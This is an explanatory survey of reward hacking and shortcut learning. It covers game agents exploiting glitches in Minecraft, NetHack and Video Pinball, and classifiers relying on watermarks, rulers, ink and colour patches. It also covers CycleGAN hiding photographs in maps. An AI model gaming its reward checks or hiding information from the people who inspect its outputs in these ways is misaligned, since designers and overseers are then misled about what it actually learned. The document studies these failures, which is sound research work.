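In two other games, the flaw was in the check for whether the agent had reached a goal. In 2022, a team led by Bowen Baker trained an agent to play Minecraft through a screen, keyboard and mouse. Minecraft players gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them gather better materials. The team first trained the agent to imitate people using a large collection of online videos, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for obtaining particular items.

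Minecraft has a recipe book that fills in the crafting grid when the player clicks on an item. If the player closes the inventory before the grid has filled, the item can appear in the inventory without any crafting. The game does not record it as crafted, and the player cannot use it. But the reward was based on the item appearing in the inventory, so the agent received the reward for a crafting table without crafting one.

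The false table earned little in the long run, because the agent needed a real one to make a wooden pickaxe and needed the pickaxe to reach the more valuable rewards. The researchers believe this is the main reason reinforcement learning failed from that starting point. The problem did not occur when they started from a model whose training had concentrated on the first few minutes of human play, in which people repeatedly make tables and simple tools. They hypothesize that this model was already good enough at real crafting to reach the later rewards, which made the glitch a poor choice.

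Klissarov and colleagues (2024) used a language model to judge what looked like progress in the dungeon game *NetHack* and turned its judgements into an extra reward for exploration. One test was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed at this, but the new agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts. The researchers then examined how the agent was reaching the goal.

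The agent had stayed on the first level, where it hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. Eating it made the character hallucinate, which in *NetHack* makes every monster look like a different, randomly chosen monster at each step. Eventually, one beside the agent looked like the Oracle. The test checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent on the screen, so it recorded a success.

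An invented example shows how waiting can be enough. Suppose the game picks each appearance evenly from 400 monsters, and the agent stands beside one monster for $T$ steps. The chance that it looks like the Oracle at least once is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{400}\right)^{T},$$

which is about 39 percent for 200 steps and 92 percent for 1,000. A check against the game's internal record of which monster stood there should remove the exploit, since hallucination changes only the appearance.

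Earlier algorithms had not found this route. Klissarov and colleagues think the extra reward led their agent to explore more of the game, including its rarer effects. Researchers can test that idea more directly by varying an agent's strength while keeping the task fixed.

### The same kind of exploit without deep learning

Murphy's program shows that an exploit does not require a neural network, and older evolutionary experiments support this. Karl Sims's tall creatures could gain speed by falling over, because a tall body that starts upright has stored energy. The distance it covers as it falls is proportional to its height, but the time the fall takes grows only with the square root of the height. A body four times as tall therefore moves about twice as fast on average, without using any muscles.

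A later experiment used physical circuits instead of a simulator. Bird and Layzell (2002) tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. They connected transistors through a board of switches and had a program evolve the switch settings. They deliberately left out capacitors, which engineers usually use to set the timing. Circuits scored higher for producing any signal, for coming close to 25,000 cycles per second and for keeping the frequency steady.

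One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its output frequency jumped about. The circuit was a radio receiver, with tracks on the board acting as an antenna and the transistors amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The program measured each output for only 2 milliseconds (50 cycles at the target frequency), and the signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

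The radio depended on a weakness in the score as well as on its surroundings. A longer measurement might have exposed the unsteady frequency, but it would not have ruled out a circuit that picked up a steadier signal from another machine.

The humanoid that slides on its hips looks similar, but its simulator did not malfunction. Trials of simulated walking robots usually end if the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Batra and colleagues (2024) removed this limit on purpose. Their method searched for many different ways of moving, which they sorted by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They had assumed that zero for both feet was impossible.

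Without the limit, the robot immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air. Its feet hardly touched the ground. Unlike Sims's creatures, this robot could keep moving this way. Dharna and colleagues compare its behavior with that of a six-legged robot in an evolutionary experiment, which flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet.

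### Is using a bug a failure?

Most of these agents succeeded by the measure used in training. Chrabaszcz and colleagues list the Q\*bert bug among their contributions, as evidence that their method can find new solutions with unprecedented scores. Human speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, also often use glitches to pass through walls or skip levels, and many of their leaderboards have separate categories for runs with and without glitches. Few would say that a speedrunner who uses a permitted glitch has played badly.

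Such agents could also help game studios find bugs before their customers do, because an agent that plays millions of episodes will try things that no human tester would. The StarCraft II team learned of a fault in its benchmark this way. But testers also have to explain what went wrong, and an agent trained for points does not do that. The researchers who trained the Q\*bert agent could neither explain the bug it found nor trigger it reliably.

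Baker and colleagues count box surfing among the strategies that show growing complexity, but in their paper's closing discussion they also list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should prevent.

The disagreement mostly goes away once one asks what task the game represents. Let $J_{\text{game}}(\pi)$ be the return that a policy $\pi$ earns in the game or simulator, and $J_{\text{task}}(\pi)$ be how well the same behaviour would do at the task the designers care about. Using a bug is a failure when $J_{\text{game}}(\pi)$ is high only because of something in the game that the task lacks. A speedrunner's task is the game itself, so the two measures are the same, but a simulator usually stands in for another task.

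| Behaviour | What it relies on | Where it would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Blinking platforms in Q\*bert | An unexplained fault in the program | Copies of the game with the same fault |
| Box surfing | A force that needs no ground | Simulators with the same rule |
| Leaving the StarCraft II battle | A handover to the built-in AI | That version of the benchmark |
| Vanishing fireballs | Errors in a learned model | Not even in the original Doom |
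| Hallucinating the Oracle | A check on appearances | That check only |
| Receiving radio signals | Computers in the laboratory | Rooms with similar signals |

The Q\*bert bug helps an agent reach the highest possible score, but it makes the results misleading for comparing learning methods, which is what researchers mostly use Atari games for. The best competing run in the same table, trained for just as long with OpenAI's evolution strategy, averaged 12,775 points. Judged by average score, the run with the bug looks about twenty times better, although most of its games scored low. Reporting the median would have hidden the few very high scores, while a note about the bug would have explained them.

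An agent can also succeed with a surprising strategy that doesn't break the simulator's physics. In a variant of hide-and-seek, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used their head start, when the seekers could not move, to push the seekers into a corner and shut them in with boxes. People in the same position might do this too.

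Ha and Schmidhuber could test their controller in the original Doom, but designers can seldom measure $J_{\text{task}}$ so directly. For the sliding humanoid, they would have to try sliding on a real robot. It might work on a smooth floor but damage the robot on a rough one. Even if it worked, it would suit someone who needed the robot to cross a room, but not someone studying how to make it walk.

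## Image classifiers that rely on watermarks and backgrounds

A classifier's shortcut is harder to spot than Q\*bert's blinking platforms, because the output is "horse" whether the classifier relied on the animal or on a caption in the corner. People who warn about this tend to repeat the same few stories, some of which have much better evidence than others.

### A tank story without a source

In the most famous story, the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passes a test on pictures that the researchers had held back, then does no better than chance on new ones. Eventually someone notices that the network had learned to recognise the weather, because all the original pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days.

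The writer Gwern Branwen spent years looking for the origin of this story and collected its versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The versions differ in almost every detail. In some, the tanks stood in sunshine. In others, the network relied on the angle of the shadows or on a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed. One person remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend" when they told it in 1992, but Hubert Dreyfus omitted the word "legend" when he repeated the story in very similar language in a book that same year.

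In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin gave the most plausible origin of the tank story. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk on a network that could detect tanks, and had pointed out that one picture was obviously sunny and the other cloudy. He suggested that the network might have learned only to tell bright from dim, but did not claim that anyone had checked whether it had.

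Branwen suspects that the talk concerned a real project at the company Philco-Ford, where Laveen Kanal and a colleague worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 report from the same group describes a filter called the Laplacian, which in its simplest form compares the brightness $I$ of each pixel with that of its four neighbours:

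$$4I(x,y)-I(x+1,y)-I(x-1,y)-I(x,y+1)-I(x,y-1).$$

Brightening the whole picture by $c$ adds $4c$ and subtracts $4c$, so the filter's output stays the same. A classifier that received only the filtered picture could not have relied on overall brightness, though the filter would have preserved sharper shadows. The link between Fredkin's talk and Kanal's project is a guess. No one has produced a report of an army network that failed this way, though nobody can prove that none ever did.

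### A classifier that researchers spoiled on purpose

Another popular story is about a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. This classifier was real, but researchers deliberately trained it to be bad. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced a method for explaining a classifier's predictions, and the researchers needed a bad classifier to test whether the explanations helped people notice the problem. They picked 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

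They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The other two labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". After answering some questions, the students saw the same pictures again, along with the parts that had most influenced each prediction.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
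| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but a second look at the same ten pictures may have helped too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Nearly half the students had already thought of snow before they saw the explanations. The case is good evidence about what people notice, but it doesn't show how often classifiers learn such a rule when nobody has arranged the pictures. Retellings often leave out that the pictures were arranged. For example, Branwen quotes a 2017 article that presents the snow detector as an accident.

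### The horse watermark

Researchers found a classifier that relied on the horse watermark, although nobody had set it up to do so. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that computer-vision researchers used for years to compare their methods on 20 kinds of object. One model was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other used *Fisher vectors*, an older technique that gathers statistics about many small patches of a picture and combines them in a weighted sum.

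The two models recognized horses almost equally well. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures of horses above the rest, was 81.60 percent for the network and 80.45 percent for the older model. But when the researchers mapped which pixels had counted towards "horse", the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag, and nobody seems to have noticed for almost a decade.

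In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, a follow-up by much the same team, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older model classified it as a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the map alone that the older model relied on the tag.

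The tag cannot explain the whole score, since four-fifths of the horse pictures lacked it. Many of those pictures came from riding competitions, and in those the model relied on hurdles and other surroundings. It also recognised boats largely by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

Lapuschkin and colleagues give two reasons for the difference between the models. The older model computes separate statistics for different areas of the picture, so it can give extra weight to a corner, much as the toy network in the star and moon experiment could rely on position. The older model also learned only from PASCAL's small and rather uniform collection, whereas the newer network had already learned from ImageNet what zebras and other horse-like animals look like.

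### How a relevance map works

The score that a classifier gives to "horse" is a single number, $f(x)$. The team's method, *layer-wise relevance propagation*, divides that number among the pixels so that the shares $R_p$ add up to the total:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

It starts at the output and works backwards. Suppose that unit $j$ in one layer of the network has relevance $R_j$, and that $z_{ij}$ is how much unit $i$ in the layer below contributed to its activity. Unit $i$ then receives

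$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

If a unit with a relevance of 6 got 2 from one input and 1 from another, the first input is assigned a relevance of 4 and the second a relevance of 2. Repeating this step down to the pixels gives the map, usually drawn as a *heatmap* with bright colours where relevance is high.

An older technique, sensitivity analysis, instead measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For an agent playing the Atari game Breakout, the relevance map was brightest on the ball itself, while the sensitivity map was brightest around it, in the places where moving the ball would have changed the agent's prediction most.

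To test the maps, Bach and colleagues scrambled regions of each picture, starting with those the maps marked as most relevant. The older model's score fell faster than when they scrambled regions in random order.

### Sorting thousands of maps

Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, and people may notice only the patterns they expect. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore had a program sort them. It computes a heatmap for every picture of a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and groups similar ones by *spectral clustering*. This technique builds a table of how alike each pair of maps is, then computes a series of numbers called eigenvalues from the table. A big jump from one eigenvalue to the next indicates well-separated groups. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

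The program found four groups among the older model's horse pictures. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the remaining two, it relied on the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

The program also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound, unlike the other model. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. In pictures of aeroplanes, this usually added a strip of plain blue sky, which the network had learned to use. When the researchers padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed strongly. They had earlier checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this shortcut.

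### A Pinball agent that never used the flippers

The same heatmaps can be made for a game-playing agent, because its network also turns a picture into scores, one for each possible action. Lapuschkin's team trained an agent that outscored people at Atari's *Video Pinball*. Late in training, the heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers, the paddles a player uses to keep the ball in play.

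The agent was steering the ball by nudging the table. A player who nudges a pinball machine too hard loses the ball to a "tilt", but the agent had learned to keep its nudges just below the game's threshold. It first sent the ball through a pipe at the top right four times, which earns an extra ball. During this stage the heatmaps highlighted the icons that count the passes. After the fourth pass they highlighted another pipe at the top left, and the agent bounced the ball through that one indefinitely.

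This is reward hacking like that in the boat race, where the scoring target also never runs out. A real pinball machine would probably tilt after a few such shoves. Lapuschkin and colleagues say that the agent did what its training objective asked, and that people might still call it cheating. They also argue that the heatmap made it obvious within one game that the agent was neglecting the flippers, whereas someone watching the screen would need many more games to notice. That seems right for the flippers, although a viewer would surely have noticed the endless bouncing.

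### What heatmaps miss

A heatmap gives the location of the evidence and leaves open what the evidence is. Bach and colleagues tried to measure a model's use of surroundings by dividing the average relevance outside the box around an object by the average inside it:

$$\mu=\frac{\text{average relevance outside the box}}{\text{average relevance inside the box}}.$$

Both averages use only pixels that counted in favour of the answer. The older model had a high $\mu$ for boats, as expected if it relied on the water. Its $\mu$ for sheep was low, which suggests that it relied on the sheep themselves. It did, but it used the texture of the wool and ignored the animal's shape, and its average precision for sheep was 49.58 percent, compared with the network's 74.04 percent. Measuring where the relevance lies could not have revealed this reliance on texture.

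A map can't mark the location of a cue that covers the whole picture, such as the brightness in the tank story. Using a program to sort the maps presumably works best when the cue keeps appearing in the same place, as the copyright tag did.

The map also depends on how people choose to compute it. For the older model, Bach's team got the best maps from a variant of the rule in which the shares don't add up to the score. A person still has to decide whether a bright patch is a legitimate cue. Hurdles are reasonable evidence that a horse is near, but they don't help a classifier find horses in a field without hurdles.

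### Animals in unfamiliar places

An experimenter can avoid these problems by changing the pictures and counting the errors. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from camera traps at 20 places in the American Southwest. Biologists leave these cameras in the wild to photograph whatever sets them off. Each camera stays put, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten of the places, then tested it on pictures taken there on other days and on pictures from nine others.

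| Pictures | Error at familiar places | Error at new places | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% |
| Whole picture, best of a burst | 14.92% | 28.69% | 92% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |
| Cropped, best of a burst | 5.52% | 12.06% | 118% |

The cameras take up to five pictures in a burst, and "best of a burst" counts a burst as correct if the network got any picture in it right. Even by that generous measure, errors roughly doubled at new places.

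Cropping removes most of the background. It cut the errors by more than half, but the proportional increase in errors at new places got slightly larger. Cropping should have closed much of that gap if memorised scenery were the only problem, so some of it must come from things that cropping leaves in, such as lighting, camera type and camera angle. Beery and colleagues think the mix of species probably does not explain the gap, because it was similar overall at the old and new places.

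The new places were in the same region and had the same animals, so this was a mild test. Researchers still use the pictures for harder tests. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with photographs from the Serengeti to test a wildlife model across continents.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Networks trained on ImageNet typically recognise objects by their texture, such as a sheep by its wool. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks had recognised separately. People and networks then assigned the pictures to 16 categories.

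Some pictures were hard for everyone, so the researchers counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1 percent of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 percent.

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness" tested whether the network's design or its training pictures caused the bias by redrawing all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. This preserved most of the shapes but made texture useless for identifying the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81 percent of the time when the two conflicted. Its design had not changed, so the training pictures must account for the shift towards shape.

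The researchers also tested a version of the network that can process only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot relate distant patches to each other. The right answer was among its top five guesses for 70.0 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 10.0 percent of the repainted ones. Small patches of texture were enough to do fairly well on the original collection, so training did little to push a network to learn shapes.

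Texture is a better cue than a copyright tag, because skin texture is a real feature of elephants. Whether relying on it counts as a shortcut depends on the conditions in which the network will be used. The network trained on repainted pictures was more accurate than the standard network under most kinds of distortion, but less accurate on blurred images and on ordinary photographs, where it scored 60.18 percent against 76.13 percent. Training on both collections and then briefly on the ordinary one again brought accuracy on ordinary photographs to 76.72 percent, slightly above the standard network's.

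### Swapped backgrounds

*Noise or Signal* (2020) measures reliance on backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them elsewhere. (Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water, uses the same trick.) Pasting leaves visible traces, and a network might stumble over those and not over the new background. The researchers therefore compare two sets of pasted pictures. In one, each object gets a background from another picture of its own class, and in the other, a background from a random class. The measure is the difference in accuracy:

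$$\text{background gap}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{same class}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{random class}}.$$

Both sets of images contain traces of pasting, so comparing the sets largely cancels out the effect of those traces. The researchers found that networks could often name the class from the background alone. When the researchers chose the most misleading background for each object, networks misclassified up to 87.5 percent of the pictures, even though they otherwise recognised the objects. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

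*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that object recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, roughly how far apart two things are in meaning. As a control, the researchers put cut-out objects on backgrounds of plain black, plain white, or random noise with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as a natural photograph. If a model recognises an object on these backgrounds but not in a particular scene, the scene is the likely cause of the failure.

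### A photograph hidden in a map

All these classifiers found a rule that happened to fit their training pictures. CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of picture, exploited its loss much as the boat exploited its points. One network, $F$, turns an aerial photograph $x$ into a street map, and another, $G$, turns the map back into a photograph. Training requires $F(x)$ to look like a real map and penalises any difference between the original and the reconstruction:

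$$\lVert G(F(x))-x\rVert.$$

The designers meant this penalty to make the map faithful to the photograph. But a map leaves out the colour of roofs and the position of trees, so many photographs share the same map. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have the correct map $m$. Then $G(m)$ is one picture and cannot match both, and

$$\lVert G(m)-x_1\rVert+\lVert G(m)-x_2\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert x_1-x_2\rVert.$$

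Faithful translation therefore cannot reduce the penalty to zero. To reduce it further, the two maps must differ, but so faintly that they still look like maps.

CycleGAN learned to hide details of aerial photographs in the maps it generated from them. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) reports that when the model turned these maps back into photographs, the results were nearly identical to the originals and included details that nobody could see in the maps. Amplifying a map's contrast revealed a fine pattern. The researchers saw this with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and with other kinds of picture as well.

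This is a hack rather than a shortcut, because hiding the photograph achieves a lower loss than the intended behaviour can. Unlike the boat's circling, it cannot be seen just by looking at the output. Dharna and colleagues add that the hidden channel makes the system vulnerable, because an attacker who alters the faint pattern can alter the reconstructed photograph.

### Models trained without labels

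Like CycleGAN, many of the large image models now in use learn from unlabelled pictures. They learn to turn any picture into a list of numbers, which other people then use to build classifiers. A shortcut in the original model can pass into every classifier built on it.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal pictures look like and flags the rest, among the tasks where researchers have seen Clever Hans behaviour. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues found such effects to be widespread in both anomaly detectors and popular general-purpose models. Performance on medical and industrial inspection images fell significantly when the data changed in plausible ways. The researchers attribute the effects mainly to the inductive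 biases of the training methods, so cleaning up the labels used to train a later classifier would not remove them.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have the same weakness to some degree. Gavrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested them on pictures whose shape and texture conflict. The models often relied on shape more than their built-in image networks did alone, but none preferred it as strongly as people do. Rewording the question could shift a model towards shape or texture without retraining, but this is a remedy only if the user already knows which cue is misleading.

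## Rulers, ink and patches in skin cancer images

The story of the skin classifier that took a ruler as a sign of cancer is retold almost as readily as the tank story, but the ruler story has a named source.

### Where the ruler story comes from

Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist at Stanford University, helped train a network on nearly 130,000 images of skin lesions. The team, with Andre Esteva as first author, reported in *Nature* in February 2017 that the network did about as well as board-certified dermatologists. Later that year, Novoa told The Daily Beast that the network was more likely to call a tumour malignant if the image contained a ruler. Dermatologists, he said, tended to measure only the lesions that concerned them. He repeated the point in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* (2018) as a small example of how biases in a dataset get into an algorithm.

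Researchers usually cite a later source, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page reply to readers' letters. Novoa is one of its five authors, and Kuprel had also worked on the *Nature* study, so the reply and the interviews come from one group and don't independently confirm each other. Neither interview gives a figure for how many images had rulers, how much a ruler raised the network's score or how many diagnoses it changed.

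Later writers have attached the ruler to the published network. In a post listed by Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, the cardiologist Eric Topol called it "the classic medical neural net fake out" and placed it in the *Nature* paper. That is a fair reading of the interviews, since Novoa was talking about that study and its data. But he didn't say whether he had seen the effect in the final network or in an earlier version, or whether rulers had helped the network match the dermatologists. (If there were rulers in the test images, the dermatologists could see them too, and they knew why a colleague would have put one there.)

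Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a network that turned out to "actually be looking for the presence of a ruler". That is a stronger claim than Novoa's, which was only that a ruler made a malignant classification more likely. A network could be influenced by rulers in that way and still rely mostly on the lesion.

Some independent support comes from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which many researchers use to train classifiers. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues painted over random areas of ISIC images for *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. In a few cases the paint covered ruler marks by chance, and the classifier then rated the lesion as less likely to be malignant. The paper cites earlier work by Rieger and colleagues, who had noticed that ruler marks occur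 more often with malignant lesions in that archive. A few images can't establish how strong the effect is, but the result comes from a different group, classifier and experiment.

### How the shortcut pays

As an invented example, suppose a training collection has 100 malignant and 100 benign lesions, and rulers appear beside 60 of the malignant ones and 20 of the benign ones. The rule "a ruler means cancer" correctly classifies 60 malignant and 80 benign lesions, or 70 percent of the 200, without using any information from the skin.

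Doctors describe such a rule by its *sensitivity*, the share of malignant lesions it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of benign lesions it clears. Both depend on when the clinic uses rulers. The last column below assumes that 5 percent of the lesions a clinic sees are malignant.

| Habit of the clinic | Sensitivity | Specificity | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures as in the training collection | 60% | 80% | 79% |
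| Measures every lesion | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Measures no lesion | 0% | 100% | 95% |

A rule that calls a lesion malignant whenever the image contains a ruler will flag every lesion in a clinic that measures them all. The rule appears to perform best in a clinic that measures none, even though it misses every cancer there.

A real network would probably combine the ruler with what it can see of the lesion. The sum is easiest in odds, the chance that a lesion is malignant divided by the chance that it is benign. If doctors' use of rulers depends only on the true diagnosis, a ruler multiplies the odds by

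$$\frac{P(\text{ruler}\mid\text{malignant})}{P(\text{ruler}\mid\text{benign})}=\frac{0.6}{0.2}=3,$$

and the absence of a ruler multiplies them by 0.4/0.8, or one half. Take a lesion that looks 30 percent likely to be malignant, which is odds of 3 to 7. With a ruler beside it the odds become 9 to 7, or 56 percent. Without one they become 3 to 14, or 18 percent.

Both corrections are accurate for the training collection and lower the loss, so training tends to keep them. In a clinic that measures every lesion, a ruler's presence gives no information about cancer, so the factor should be 1, but the network still triples the odds. It then rates harmless moles above 50 percent likely to be cancer when it would otherwise have rated them at 30 percent.

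The *AUC* (area under the curve), a popular measure, would not detect this. It is the probability that a classifier scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tripling the odds of every lesion doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays the same even as false alarms increase.

### Violet ink on the same moles

Surgeons mark skin with gentian violet, a purple-blue ink, before they cut. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested how the ink affects the diagnoses of a network that European regulators had approved as a medical device. The network was trained on more than 120,000 *dermoscopic* images, which doctors take through a lighted magnifier held against the skin.

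The researchers used 130 lesions, 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles. They photographed each one without ink and then with it. They also cropped the images by hand to remove the ink and keep the lesion. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Images | Melanomas flagged | Moles cleared | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 90 of 107 (84.1%) | 0.969 |
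| With ink | 23 of 23 (100%) | 49 of 107 (45.8%) | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 (100%) | 104 of 107 (97.2%) | 0.993 |

Ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58, and the share of lesions flagged by the network that were melanomas fell from 56 percent to 28 percent. The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922, as one would expect if the ink pushed most scores up together. A reader who saw only the AUC might think the ink had little effect.

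The comparison between bare and inked skin is very direct because each lesion serves as its own control. Slight differences in angle or lighting between two photographs of the same mole can hardly account for 41 extra false alarms. The cropped images are harder to interpret. The network did better on them than on the images that never had ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may have cut out other distractions or made the lesion fill more of the frame.

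Heatmaps also linked the blue marks to the false alarms. Winkler's team suggests that ink may have been more common on melanomas in the training images, which would make it a shortcut like the ruler. The team advises doctors to keep ink out of images meant for such a network. It is much less certain whether ink helps the network find melanomas, because there were only 23 of them and the improvement came from a single lesion.

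### Scale bars from six manufacturers

The closest thing to a controlled test of rulers is a study of their digital counterpart, the scale bar at the edge of a dermoscopic image. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues took images of 130 lesions, again 23 melanomas and 107 moles, and digitally added six kinds of scale bar in the styles of different manufacturers. Including the set without bars, they had 910 images, which they ran through Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images.

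Adding a bar by computer isolates the effect of the mark even better than drawing on skin, because both versions come from the same photograph. On the plain images, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87.0 percent, a specificity of 87.9 percent and an AUC of 0.953. None of the six bars changed the sensitivity significantly, but four cut the specificity to between 0 and 43.9 percent. Two of those four also lowered the AUC significantly, to 0.520 in the worse case.

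At a specificity of zero, the classifier flagged all 107 harmless moles as malignant. The researchers reported sensitivities between 87 and 95.7 percent with scale bars. If that range covers all six bars, the classifier also missed at least one melanoma. An AUC of 0.520 means that it had almost lost the ability to tell melanomas from harmless moles. This is worse than a uniform rise in malignancy scores, which would have kept the lesions in the same order.

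The other two bars had no significant effect on specificity. The finding therefore does not apply to all scale bars, even for a single classifier, and a manufacturer that tested its product with only one of these two bars would have found nothing wrong.

The experiment also doesn't establish why the harmful bars caused errors. The classifier may have learned from its training images to associate a certain bar with melanoma. Or it may have misclassified images because their style of bar was rare or absent in training. The bar causes the error in both cases, but only the first is a shortcut. Distinguishing them would require counting the bars in the training images or training a second network without them.

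### Coloured patches and a partial repair

Nauta and colleagues could do both, because the ISIC images are public. Of their 19,298 benign images, 8,973 contained a coloured patch (a chart for checking colours), while none of their 2,506 malignant images did. They held back a fifth of the images for testing and trained VGG16, a standard network, on the rest. They classed a lesion as malignant if the network's predicted probability of malignancy was 0.4 or more.

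The classifier's specificity was 99.9 percent on benign test images with a patch and 53.7 percent on benign images without one. When the researchers painted skin over the patches, specificity fell to 78.8 percent, so the patch itself accounts for about 21 of the 46 points of difference. The researchers suspect that the other 25 arise because patches occur more often beside lesions that are easy to recognise as benign.

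The test set's overall specificity of 75.0 percent does not show any of this. A clinic that used no patches could expect a specificity closer to 54 percent.

The reverse experiment matters more for patients. The researchers inserted patches into 361 malignant images, after excluding any in which the patch would have covered part of the lesion. Sensitivity fell from 88.6 to 19.1 percent, or from about 320 cancers recognised to 69. The patch changed the classification of 69.5 percent of the images, and of about 78 percent of those the network had originally classified correctly. Rulers and ink mainly create a risk of false alarms, but with patches the same kind of shortcut leads the network to classify cancers as harmless.

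To repair the network, the researchers painted over the patches in the training images and trained it again.

| Test | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, whole test set | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| Specificity, whole test set | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| Benign verdicts changed by removing the patch | 21.1% | 0.6% |
| Malignant verdicts changed by adding a patch | 69.5% | 33.5% |

By the third row, the repair looks almost complete, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. In the fourth row, however, a patch still changed a third of the classifications of malignant lesions, and sensitivity on those images fell from 83.9 to 51.2 percent.

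This is odd because the retrained network had never seen a patch, so it could not have learned that patches go with benign lesions. To check whether the inserted patches were hiding something important, the researchers painted plain skin over the same areas instead. The large drops disappeared, so the patches themselves had caused them. The researchers' best guess is that a bright disc is so unlike anything in the new training images that the network's output becomes unreliable. If so, some of the original network's errors probably had the same cause, and the scale bars may have worked the same way.

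The repair may have another weakness. All the patches had been in benign images, so all the painted areas were as well, and the network could have learned that painted skin means a benign lesion. Nauta and colleagues raise this possibility and find little evidence for it, but their figures contain a hint of it. When they painted random areas of test images that had never had a patch, sensitivity fell by 3.2 points for the original network and 7.5 for the retrained one, while specificity rose by 2.2 and 4.6 points. Both networks classified more lesions as benign, and the shift was about twice as large for the retrained one. Some of the paint covered parts of lesions, which may explain part of the shift. In case the problem grows with stronger networks, the researchers suggest painting random areas during training so that paint no longer predicts the diagnosis.

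Rieger and colleagues had earlier tried to remove the same shortcut by penalising the network during training for relying on the patch, without altering the images.

### Looking for cues that nobody has named

Researchers can insert or remove a mark only if they already suspect it and a program can find its outline. Coloured patches meet both conditions, but a slight difference in lighting between two hospitals meets neither.

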